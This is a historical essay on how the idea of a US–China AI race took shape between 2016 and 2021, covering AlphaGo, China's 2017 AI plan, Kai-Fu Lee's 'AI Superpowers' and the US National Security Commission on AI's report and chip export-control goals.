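# How the idea of a US–China AI race took shape before 2024

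## How AI came to be described as a US–China contest, 2016–2018

The idea of an "AI race" between the United States and China treats the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest that one country will win and the other will lose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history hostile to the idea, dates American fears of losing to China to 2017. Between March 2016 and November 2017, a Google program beat the best players of the board game Go, the Chinese government published a national AI plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world, and the chairman of Google's parent company told a Washington audience that China was catching up fast.

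Describing AI as a race assumes that there are two competitors, that there is a finish line, and that coming second means losing. How well these assumptions fit depends on how one thinks of AI. A finish line makes some sense if the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans do, though definitions vary. The first country to build AGI might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Others think of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which pays off as firms and public services across the economy adopt it, a process economists call diffusion. On this view, who puts an invention to use matters more than who invents it. Training and running AI systems also takes computing power, or compute, which depends on advanced chips.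 That is why the United States later turned to export controls, which limit sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them.

Several groups of writers took up the idea of an AI contest before 2024, but they disagreed about what it was for. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned Beijing investor, wrote mostly about markets in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Fortune (2018) summarized his case as China's data, fierce business competition and state support together giving it the advantage. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and which reported in 2021, was concerned with military and national power, as were war novels such as *2034* (2021). A smaller academic literature of models and research agendas dealt with rivals trying to build and control very powerful AI, up to AGI, and the precautions they might skip. Scholars of China studied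 Chinese documents, as Ding did in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018).

### AlphaGo in China

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a deep-learning program from the British company DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer cannot win by checking them all. Most Americans barely noticed the match, but in China, Kai-Fu Lee writes, more than 280 million people watched, and an "artificial intelligence fever" took hold overnight among investors, company founders and students.

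The second match took place in May 2017 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, who was 19. Reuters (2017) reported that Chinese officials and Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, watched Ke lose the first game, while Google was hoping Beijing would let it back into the Chinese market. Ke lost all three games. Sixth Tone (2017) quoted him telling reporters that AlphaGo had played more like a human the year before and was now "playing more like a god of Go".

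Chinese fans had watched the first match live, but shortly before this one began, a government directive banned all live coverage, including text commentary. Users of the social network Weibo complained bitterly. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) pointed to the awkwardness of Google's logos on the live streams, while Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) attributed the ban to the humiliation of a national champion. Either way, the popular excitement that Lee describes started with the 2016 match.

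The Go defeats may have contributed to the national plan of July 2017. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told *The New York Times* anonymously that the defeats had played a role, Quartz reported, and the plan came out less than two months after Ke resigned his last game. But much of the plan was older than the match with Ke. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that China's technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, made suggestions for China's AI development in the journal *Engineering* five months before the Wuzhen match. The paper's keywords were big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, human–machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems, and the same five topics head the plan's list of basic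 theories to research. Pan later became head of the 27-member committee that advised the government on carrying the plan out, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. His paper appeared after Lee Sedol's defeat, so the first match may have influenced it. The second match can at most have sped up, or raised the priority of, a project that Chinese scientists were already working on.

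### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and within two weeks four Western specialists had put the whole of it into English. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) the drafters call AI "a new focus of international competition". The major developed countries, they write, are making it a national strategy, and China must seize the initiative and build a "first-mover advantage". They set their goals in three steps:

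| By | Standing sought | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

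The figures in these goals measure the size of an industry in Chinese currency. None of them measures distance from the United States.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan gave many reasons for developing AI besides competition. AI was to drive an economy whose growth had entered a "new normal", and to help with an ageing population, medical care, pensions, crowded cities and the courts. The plan also called for systems that could track the public's mood and give early warning of threats to "social stability", in other words surveillance. It mentioned defence throughout, usually by calling for civilian and military researchers to share platforms and results. Companies were to choose the technical routes and lead on products, while the state planned, funded, regulated and trained people. The plan also warned of job losses and invasions of privacy, and called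 for the first AI laws and safety assessments by 2025.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's government issued in 2017, listed both strengths and weaknesses. China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents, led in voice and image recognition, and had huge amounts of data and a large, willing market. But it was "lacking major original results" in basic theory and core algorithms, and it lagged in high-end chips, key equipment, materials and software. Its laboratories and firms did not yet have international influence, and the supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". The proposed remedies included new university departments, recruitment of leading scientists from abroad, and research on processors designed for neural networks, the kind of program that deep learning uses. Lis Siegel, an Oxford doctoral researcher who studies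 the origins of the race idea, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that China in 2017 saw itself as the underdog. The weaknesses listed in the plan support her view, although a government that thinks itself behind may still intend to come first. Readers have argued ever since over how literally to take the plan, and over whether its Chinese wording promises that China will become "the" or only "a" primary centre of AI innovation.

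### Whose Sputnik moment?

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first human-made satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Americans could see it pass overhead at night and pick up its radio signal, and many concluded that the Soviets had overtaken them in technology. In Lee's account, the US government then created the space agency NASA, heavily subsidized mathematics and science teaching, and entered a space race that ended, for most purposes, when Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon 12 years later. A "Sputnik moment" has since meant a rival's feat that frightens a country into a national effort.

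When people first applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to AI, they were describing China's alarm. Axios reported in the week of the plan's release that the Go defeat had given China a Sputnik moment, crediting the comparison to *The New York Times*. An August article that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reposted from the press (CNAS, 2017) said that this time the wake-up call had gone to China and not to the United States. Lee's book made this version famous, though he adds that the Chinese reaction "didn't quite rival" the American one of 1957. He had some stake in the story, as the head of a venture-capital fund in the Beijing district where he saw the excitement. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities to argue that international capital and the Chinese state had by then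 come to talk about AI in converging ways, in which case the phrase served both.

By the autumn, Americans were describing China's plan, itself a response to China's own Sputnik moment, as a Sputnik moment for the United States. Transformer recounts that the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that called the new contest at least as consequential as the space race. Robert Work, until recently the deputy secretary of defense, said that the highest levels of the US government had to respond to the Chinese strategy, as they had to Sputnik. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) relays his remarks from the trade publication *Breaking Defense*.

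The second version of the analogy is weaker. Sputnik was a finished machine that anyone with a radio could hear, whereas the plan was a set of targets, and its drafters said in the same document that they were behind. The space race also came to have a goal, sending a person to the Moon and back. Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, pointed out in August 2017 that this was a simple, clear objective and that the plan had nothing comparable (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*). The analogy works better as a call to spend money on science, since Sputnik had led to such spending.

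### Putin's sentence

The best-known line of the period came from Russia. In a televised "science lesson" to open the Russian school year on 1 September 2017, Putin said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) takes the quotation from the state-funded broadcaster RT. The news site GantNews reported that in the same talk Putin said it would be better if no single "pair of hands" gained a monopoly, and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its AI with the world as it shared nuclear technology.

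Accounts of the remark mostly left out those qualifications. Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence* (2017) began with a paraphrase in which whoever "reaches a breakthrough" will dominate the world, which suggests a race with a finish line more than Putin's quoted words do. The next year *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, opened by presenting the remark as the moment when AI moved from the laboratories to the forefront of world politics. A sentence in a school broadcast is poor evidence of Russian policy and no evidence of Chinese policy, but it gave American writers a head of state's claim about the stakes that was far larger than the industrial targets in the Chinese plan.

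### Schmidt's warnings

On 1 November 2017 Schmidt spoke at a CNAS conference on AI and security, in a talk recorded in *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He was then Alphabet's executive chairman and head of an outside board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, but he spoke in a personal capacity. He told the audience that he had read the strategy China had announced: by 2020 the Chinese would have caught up, by 2025 they would be "better than us", and by 2030 they would "dominate the industries of AI". He had been impressed that all of China's top computer scientists turned up at Wuzhen.

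Schmidt's summary was stronger than the document, whose goal for 2025 was a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications", which is much less than being better than the United States. His own forecast was also milder than his summary. Asked whether the United States would still be dominant in five years, he said he assumed the American lead would last that long, that the two countries might be "kind of" level by then, and that it was hard to see China getting ahead in that time.

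Eric Schmidt argued that the United States needed a national effort like the one after Sputnik, and the remedies he proposed were mostly civilian and rather liberal. He wanted more public money for basic research, which the Trump administration's budget proposed to cut, and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians. He also wanted an AI institute for the military, where he said soldiers were still retyping data from one screen into another. He thought the United States should be "more like us" and not copy Chinese policy. When a State Department official suggested that an AI arms race was coming, Schmidt objected to the term. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) gives part of his reason, which was that defining AI as a weapon is limiting at best. He doubted that anyone could keep the technology from other countries, because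 the mathematics was widely understood and AI has no equivalent of uranium that a government can lock up. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, nevertheless recommended tighter export controls on the machines that make chips, which can be stopped at the border.

His warning had little to do with AGI. Asked about a future conflict of "superintelligence against superintelligence", he put the idea in "the movie department". He said current systems were good at imprecise pattern matching, and anything more was some time away. When the moderator asked what puts a company ahead, he named highly trained mathematicians and large amounts of data, but not compute.

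The headlines left out most of this. The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) reported the same talk. So did the Washington Examiner, whose headline said "China's military" planned to dominate AI, although Schmidt had spoken of industries. Some informed observers defended the warning itself. A December commentary on the Council on Foreign Relations blog (2017) supported Schmidt and rejected the cliché that Chinese engineers can only copy. It pointed out that Chinese programmers now routinely won international machine-learning competitions, and that the Chinese company Baidu had achieved better-than-human speech recognition a year before any Western firm. It placed China close behind the United States and gaining quickly, but not in the lead.

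Technology executives also cited competition with China when seeking government money or arguing against restrictions. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of the AI laboratory OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up; one official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on existing technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

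## Kai-Fu Lee's case that the fastest adopter of AI would lead

Lee drew on his own career in *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, whereas most American warnings about Chinese AI in 2017 had relied on a government plan or a remark by a head of state. He took a doctorate in AI at Carnegie Mellon University, started Microsoft's research laboratory in China, launched Google's Chinese business in 2005, and left Google in 2009 to found Sinovation Ventures, a venture-capital firm in Beijing. He had competed with Chinese internet companies and now invested in them. He predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI, and he thought this could happen even if American researchers kept making most of the discoveries.

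### Why discovery would matter less

Lee's case depends on his view that deep learning was the only true breakthrough in 60 years of AI, as he writes in *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), an essay adapted from his book *AI Superpowers*. A deep-learning program is trained on many labelled examples, such as loans that borrowers repaid and loans they did not, and finds the patterns that separate the two groups, including some too faint for a person to notice. According to Diaz's reading notes on the book, Lee dates the breakthrough to the mid-2000s, when Geoffrey Hinton found an efficient way to train many-layered networks, and to 2012, when Hinton's team easily won an international computer-vision contest. Lee saw most of what newspapers had since reported as breakthroughs as the same technique applied to new fields.

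If the difficult abstract work was over, what remained was to apply it, much as 19th-century businesses used electricity to cook food, light rooms and run machines. Lee calls this a move from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. Brilliant researchers lose much of their advantage in the age of implementation because, as he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, many practitioners already know the algorithms. Speed, capital, hard work and data then decide who does best.

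Lee adds that the world was moving from an age of expertise to an age of data. Deep learning needs computing power, engineers and data. In his view, more computing power and engineering skill help little past a threshold, while more data keeps making a program more accurate, so he thinks an average engineer with far more data can beat one of the best in the world. Towson (2023), who heard Lee present the book in Beijing, reports that Lee thought the US and China had both passed the threshold already, so any advantage would come from data.

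Both claims make China's shortage of elite scientists less important. But Lee's argument would fail if there were another discovery on the scale of deep learning, because the advantage would return to the country with the best researchers, which Lee was sure was the United States. He wrote that about half of the top 100 AI researchers and engineers already worked for Google. In a television interview with Fareed Zakaria, excerpted in Writer Interviews' *Kai-Fu Lee* (2018), he said that the United States "has been and is and will be ahead in the research".

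### The four ingredients

Lee lists four things an AI superpower needs: abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. SuperSummary's study guide to *AI Superpowers* says he gives China the lead in all four, but his own account is more mixed.

Lee's best-known line is that if data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia. When Gardels, the editor of *The WorldPost*, asked him about this, Lee divided data into breadth, quality and depth. He called the two countries roughly even on breadth, the number of users, because the best American companies draw users from all over the world. He gave the Americans a distinct advantage on quality, meaning how well organizations structure and label their records. China led only on depth, or how much a company knows about each user. Chinese people bought groceries, paid utility bills, booked trains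 and took out loans on their phones. According to Lee, the average Chinese internet user spent half of all time online inside one app, Tencent's WeChat. The advantage he describes, a detailed record of how Chinese consumers live, is narrower than the Saudi Arabia line suggests. Towson adds that Chinese business data was far less developed because state-owned firms were slow to digitize.

Lee clearly rates China's entrepreneurs above America's, and he attributes the difference to copying. A Silicon Valley company that sees a rival succeed with something like Instagram tends to do something else. In China, dozens of companies would copy it at once, and weak intellectual property protection meant that a good idea alone could not keep competitors away, so founders had to build something expensive to imitate. The restaurant-review site Dianping, for example, took on delivery itself, with its own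 payment system and scooter riders. Its American counterpart, Yelp, tried delivery but relied mostly on the restaurants' own arrangements, and withdrew.

Lee also uses eBay as an example. It entered China by buying a local auction site in 2002, then slowed the site down by routing its traffic through the United States. Jack Ma's Taobao copied eBay's best features, held each buyer's money until the goods arrived and let sellers list for free. Within a few years eBay had left China. When Lee ran Google's Chinese business, he saw the company make a similar mistake. It was reluctant to build a separate version of its search engine for Chinese users.

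The United States has more of the best scientists, but Lee gives more weight to the number of competent engineers. He recalls lecturing at the University of Science and Technology of China in 1999 to students who worked hard but had little access to good equipment or teaching material. By 2018 such students could read new papers online as soon as they appeared and watch subtitled lectures by leading American researchers. China therefore had, or would soon have, a very large number of competent AI engineers. Whether this makes up for having fewer first-rate scientists depends entirely on whether Lee was right that the age of discovery had ended.

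Lee again prefers China on policy. He calls its approach "techno-utilitarian" because officials accept some waste if the technology spreads faster, whereas he thinks American politics punishes public investments that fail. Diaz describes how China's guiding funds work. The government puts money into a private venture fund, caps its own return at perhaps 10 percent and lets the other investors keep the rest of the gains, which makes backing a risky start-up much more attractive. Lee writes that Chinese venture investors supplied 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, passing the Americans for the first time. He also points out that American lobbyists persuaded Congress that year to leave lorries out of a bill meant to speed up self-driving vehicles, while China was building roads and whole cities to suit self-driving vehicles.

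### The four waves

Lee divides the uses of AI into four waves, which began at different times and overlap. Internet AI learns from what people click and buy, and mostly recommends things to them. Business AI looks for patterns in records that companies and hospitals already hold, for instance to predict which borrowers will default. Perception AI interprets what cameras, microphones and other sensors pick up; KFC customers in China could already pay by showing their faces. Autonomous AI combines the other three and adds movement, in self-driving cars, drones and fruit-picking robots.

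For each wave Lee's book splits 100 points of strength between the two countries, in 2018 and five years later:

| Wave | What it learns from | China–US, 2018 | China–US, forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Clicks, views and purchases | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | Companies' and institutions' own records | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 60–40 | 80–20 |
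| Autonomous AI | All of these, plus machines acting in the world | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee's splits follow from his ingredients. American firms were far ahead in business AI because they kept orderly records. China led in perception AI partly because, in Lee's view, Chinese consumers were more willing to trade privacy for convenience. He expected Chinese companies to close a very large gap in autonomous AI because their government would let them test on the road. More testing would produce more data, which would improve the vehicles, and China would eventually export them.

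Adding up the columns in tens gives the United States a lead of 27 to 13 in 2018 and China a lead of 22 to 18 five years later, the score Diaz reports. China gains nine points, four of them from autonomous AI, the wave that Lee himself called the most difficult. But China's final lead depends on perception AI, without which the United States would still be ahead by 16 to 14. The sum also treats the four waves as equally important, without any particular reason. The numbers are Lee's judgement and are not based on any measurement that a reader could repeat. His five-year period ended just after the release of ChatGPT, an American product that does not fit neatly into any of the four waves.

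### Two powers and everyone else

Lee expected the gap between China and the United States to be much smaller than the gap between those two countries and the rest of the world. He reasoned that a company with more users collects more data, uses it to build a better product, and so attracts more users. This favours companies that are already large, and nearly all of those were American or Chinese. He cited an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI would add almost $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70 percent of the gain going to the two countries. He also expected poorer countries to lose the route by which South Korea and China had grown, because robots would take away the advantage of cheap factory labour.

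Lee told Gardels that in ten years American companies might hold North America, Europe and Australia, mostly by running their own platforms there, while Chinese companies might spread through Southeast Asia, Africa and part of South America, mostly by investing in local firms. When Gardels suggested that Europe was more or less an American tech colony, Lee agreed, though he noted that European privacy law was distinctive. He thought separate zones would make conflict less likely, because two systems that hardly met could coexist and learn from each other. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, called the same prediction "alarming", with smaller countries forced to line up behind one power or the other.

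AGI plays no part in Lee's case. He defined general AI demandingly, to include planning, common sense, creativity and even self-awareness and emotions, and thought there was no known engineering path to it. He wrote that it would need dozens of big breakthroughs, and that the field had made one in six decades. His race therefore has no finish line, and the country that leads it grows richer and sells more abroad but does not gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to HKICPA's *AI Superpowers*, a review in a Hong Kong accountants' magazine, he did not believe that existing AI could produce a superintelligence that destroys civilization, but feared that humans might destroy it on their own.

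### Jobs as the real crisis

Lee worried most about AI's effect on jobs. He estimated that within about 15 years AI would be technically able to do 40 to 50 percent of the jobs in the United States, but he expected a smaller effect on unemployment, an increase of perhaps 20 to 25 percent. Radiologists, paralegals and accountants were at risk along with truck drivers and assembly-line workers, because the risk depends on how repetitive a task is, not how much schooling it takes.

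Lee gave two reasons to doubt that AI would follow steam and electricity, which are usually said to have created more jobs than they destroyed. First, steam power broke skilled crafts into simple steps that untrained people could do, whereas information technology has mostly helped skilled people manage with fewer assistants. Second, the earlier changes took a century or more, which gave people time to invent new jobs. Lee expected the change from AI to take about one generation, because a company can copy software across the world at once.

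Lee opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because many people get their sense of purpose from work. He wanted governments to raise the pay and standing of jobs that need human warmth, such as teaching, nursing and care of the elderly. In one of his examples, AI makes the diagnosis at a clinic, and a caregiver with four years of training, rather than a doctor's ten, has time to listen to the patient. The idea came from his treatment for lymphoma, which began in 2013 and persuaded him that he had cared too much about work.

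Lee argued that because both countries would face the same crisis, they should learn from each other's experience. He told Gardels that an AI arms race would be "a grave mistake", because AI is more like the spread of electricity than like nuclear weapons. He ended a 2018 *New York Times* essay, *What China Can Teach the U.S. About Artificial Intelligence*, by hoping that an apparent zero-sum battle could become a chance to learn across cultures. He wanted the countries to cooperate by exchanging ideas and open research, with no treaty or institution to support it.

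Lee argues for caring less about who wins, but he uses the logic of a race while making that argument, a difficulty he does not quite face. When IEEE Spectrum asked whether society might decide against automation, he said that a single government could slow it down but humanity could not. If the United States held back self-driving trucks to protect drivers, he said, China would catch up and export its own trucks, and the Americans would have to give in anyway.

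### What readers kept

Most coverage of Lee's book focused on the contest between the US and China. *The Economist* ran its summary under a headline saying that China would win the struggle for AI supremacy. After Lee spoke at New York University, NYU Tandon carried an item with a headline about a "war" that China could win in two years. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* gives the answer "Not the U.S." and reports that Lee said China had taken the lead, although his book gave the Americans a nine-to-one lead in two of the four waves of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations titled his lecture there *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. Senator Mark Warner recommended the book for a 2018 reading list.

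Some reviewers who noticed the book's other half disliked it. New York Journal of Books' *AI Superpowers* called it "really two books", praised the one about competing companies, and advised computer scientists to leave economics to economists. IEEE Spectrum described the change of subject as "something of a bait and switch", though its interviewer then spent most of the conversation on jobs. Despite its headline, Pacific Standard's *Inside the U.S. and China's Incoming Artificial Intelligence Cold War* ends with Lee's chapters on love and care, and asks which country is better placed to put human beings at the centre of AI. It still picks a winner, the United States, though with conditions.

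Lee bears some of the responsibility. He admitted that the word "superpowers" in his title suggested confrontation, but he kept it. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding argued in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review for *Foreign Affairs*, that his warnings against zero-sum thinking came "too little, too late" in a book with that title and tone. This seems right, because readers who have just seen a forecast that China wins 22 to 18 are unlikely to decide that the score doesn't matter.

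### The objections

Zwetsloot and colleagues admired Lee's account of Chinese companies and his chapters on jobs, but disputed the argument in between. They denied that deep learning was a single breakthrough, since its basic ideas were decades old and later progress had come from a long series of small and medium-sized innovations, helped by faster chips and bigger data sets. If those innovations were still arriving, laboratories doing fundamental research would keep finding things that companies rushing to make a profit would miss, and Lee agreed that the United States was stronger in such research. He and his critics disagreed much less about each country's strengths than about whether the period of discovery had ended, which they noted Lee had done little to show.

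The reviewers also criticized the comparison of data with oil. A barrel of oil will run almost any engine, but a data set mostly helps with questions about its own subject. Records of what Chinese readers click on will help a company choose news stories for Chinese readers, and street camera footage will help with facial recognition. It is hard to see how either would improve a submarine or a missile. The reviewers wrote that Lee says little about why such narrow advantages should have large geopolitical effects. They also doubted that Chinese companies could fully use their data, since insiders at Tencent described departments that struggled to combine theirs.

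Lee partly conceded this point in his answers. Asked whether Tencent really had more data than Google, he replied that Google probably had more users, but that its data from Estonia might not help its work in India, so rich data about one population was better. That is a fair defence of Tencent in China, but it also supports his critics, because data that does not carry over from Estonia to India may not carry over from China to Indonesia, where he expected Chinese companies to do well. His reason was that the two populations were alike, young and on lower incomes. In Evdaimon (2023), an interview five years after *AI Superpowers*, he still stood by the claim that data is the new oil, but said the days when China's internet giants could do whatever they wanted were over. By then the government had restrained the largest companies and passed a privacy law.

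The reviewers also thought Lee too kind to Chinese industrial policy. China had announced a $150 billion semiconductor fund, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while the South Korean company Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Lee's book defended some waste as necessary for moving fast, but that does not explain why most of the announced money went unspent. *The Economist*, in a review reprinted by the Star Tribune, suggested that Chinese consumers might object more to surveillance as they grew richer, and that Chinese capitalism, only 30 years old, was too young to provide the comparisons Lee's claims needed.

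Lee ran a fund that invested in Chinese start-ups, which probably benefited from his widely read book predicting that Chinese AI companies would win. Reviewers made little of this. McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, mentioned that Lee was a major force in Chinese start-ups and recommended the book. Zwetsloot and colleagues treated his career as a qualification, as Lee did himself when he told Gardels that he could write from long experience of both countries. Diaz, however, called the book "credible propaganda".

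Lee did not hide his interest, since he mentions his fund in the book. He also gave the Americans 90 points out of 100 in two waves and spent the last third of the book on the harm that his industry might do, which a salesman would hardly have done. The conflict of interest is more direct in the 2023 interview, where Lee, by then an investor in 12 Chinese semiconductor companies, suggested that China could cope with American export controls on chips. The interviewer was a former colleague whose employer had put money into two of Lee's funds. None of this refutes what Lee says about data or entrepreneurs, which readers can check against other evidence. The conflict matters more for the scores in his table, which rest only on his judgement.

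## The US National Security Commission's case that America must win

A month before Lee's book came out, Congress used Section 1051 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019 to set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which would advise the president and Congress on what the same contest meant for national defence. In the *Preface* to their final report, the commissioners write that Congress asked them to study American competitiveness, research funding and the workforce, as well as the military risks and ethics of AI.

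Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce selected the Commission's 15 members, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt was the chair and Robert Work the vice chair. Both had invoked Sputnik in 2017. Four other members came from companies that sold cloud computing to the government: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI work in Google's cloud division. The rest included a NASA scientist, a former communications regulator, a university president and Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET.

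The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and sent Congress recommendations as they went. Congress put some of these into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The commissioners submitted the final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI's *Final report* (2021) runs to 751 pages with its appendices.

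### The argument

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* starts from the claim that a machine able to "perceive, evaluate, and act more quickly and accurately than a human" gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. A country that gets better at AI would therefore get stronger in most respects.

The commissioners wrote that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change. They also called China an AI peer in many areas. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* gives a more careful assessment. The leading indexes still put the United States ahead, but the gap was closing quickly, and China stood "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in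 the coming decade. Both the wording and the date are close to the goal China's 2017 AI plan had set for 2030, so the commissioners were in effect judging that China could meet its own target.

The commissioners' evidence included Chinese advances in language processing and facial recognition, respected research papers, large venture investments and the 5G networks that Chinese companies were building around the world. They added that none of this would worry them from a security perspective if China did not have a "single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests." This is their main difference from Lee, who described many of the same companies but saw mostly a commercial contest. The commissioners cared about commercial success because of what the Chinese state might do with it.

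The claim that America was unprepared has the most detailed support. Federal spending on research and development had fallen to 0.7 percent of national income in 2018, from more than 2 percent at its peak. The government had tightened visas for skilled workers while talking about a global competition for talent. In 2018 Congress had told the Commerce Department to list the "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed export controls, but by March 2021 the department had not named any. The commissioners also warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster. This claim could be true even if China was not about to take the lead, because the armed forces could be slow to use AI either way.

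The commissioners complained that the American government had left too much to private companies and had no one in charge. They concluded that the government had to organize a response, starting with a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House under the vice president. The council would write a national technology strategy and bring departments' budgets into line with it. The commissioners denied that they wanted a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or a copy of China's "military-civil fusion", in which civilian and military developers share their work.

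Schmidt had been blunter about China the year before. In August 2020 he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* through Harvard's Belfer Center. They called China a full-spectrum peer competitor in both commercial and military uses of AI, rejecting the common label "near-peer", and warned that it was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI during the next decade. The Commission used the milder phrase "peer in many areas". It also forecast a Chinese lead in innovation, whereas Allison and Schmidt wrote mainly about use, as Lee had. Both documents looked ten years ahead, but Schmidt helped produce both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent warnings would have been.

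### "AI-ready" by 2025

The report's best-known deadline is 2025, by which time the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were to be "AI-ready", as The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds* reported. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as service members having basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The goal concerns networks, data and people, so a military could meet it without any new weapons.

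The commissioners thought battles would be decided by how well the military's computers could exchange data. To hit a target, a military usually passes data from a sensor through a series of people to a ship, aircraft or gun that can fire. AI could automate some of the steps in between, and later connect many sensors and weapons in a web, but only if the services' computers can exchange data. The commissioners therefore wanted the Pentagon to set performance goals for readiness and define a joint network by the end of 2021, and to give up weapons unsuited to this kind of war. They thought the greatest obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, and proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government employees, a civilian reserve of technologists, and a corps for digital specialists modelled on the Army Medical Corps.

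The commissioners proposed spending $40 billion to expand AI research and open it to more people, and called this a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They wanted an attitude like the one that built the interstate highways, and envisaged hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending. They wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. Part of the money would pay for a national research infrastructure of cloud computing, data and test beds, so that researchers outside the largest companies could do serious work. The commissioners also wanted easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants, as Schmidt had in 2017.

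### Two generations ahead in chips

The Commission's most exact goal was for the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in the most advanced chips. A chip generation, or node, is a step in manufacturing that packs more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. Each step lets a chip do more calculations with the same amount of electricity. Manufacturers name the steps in nanometres (nm), for example 14, 10, 7 and 5, although the numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. A new generation has usually arrived every two or three years, so a two-generation lead is roughly four to six years.

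In early 2021 the most advanced factories were making 5 nm chips, while China's best chipmaker, SMIC, was producing at 14 nm. The goal was therefore to preserve an existing gap, and The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* noted that this would turn a long-standing practice of American regulators into official policy. But the leading factories were in Taiwan and South Korea. The commissioners admitted that the United States relied almost entirely on foreign producers for cutting-edge chips, so other countries held part of its lead over China. They wanted public funding and tax credits to bring advanced factories back to America.

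The commission also wanted to slow China down by limiting its access to the machines that make chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion, uses a longer wavelength and sharpens the image with a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. Khan and Flynn (2020) explained why China was vulnerable to such limits. Only the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold lithography equipment that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm or below, and only ASML made EUV machines. China produced about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment and could not replace the essential imports.

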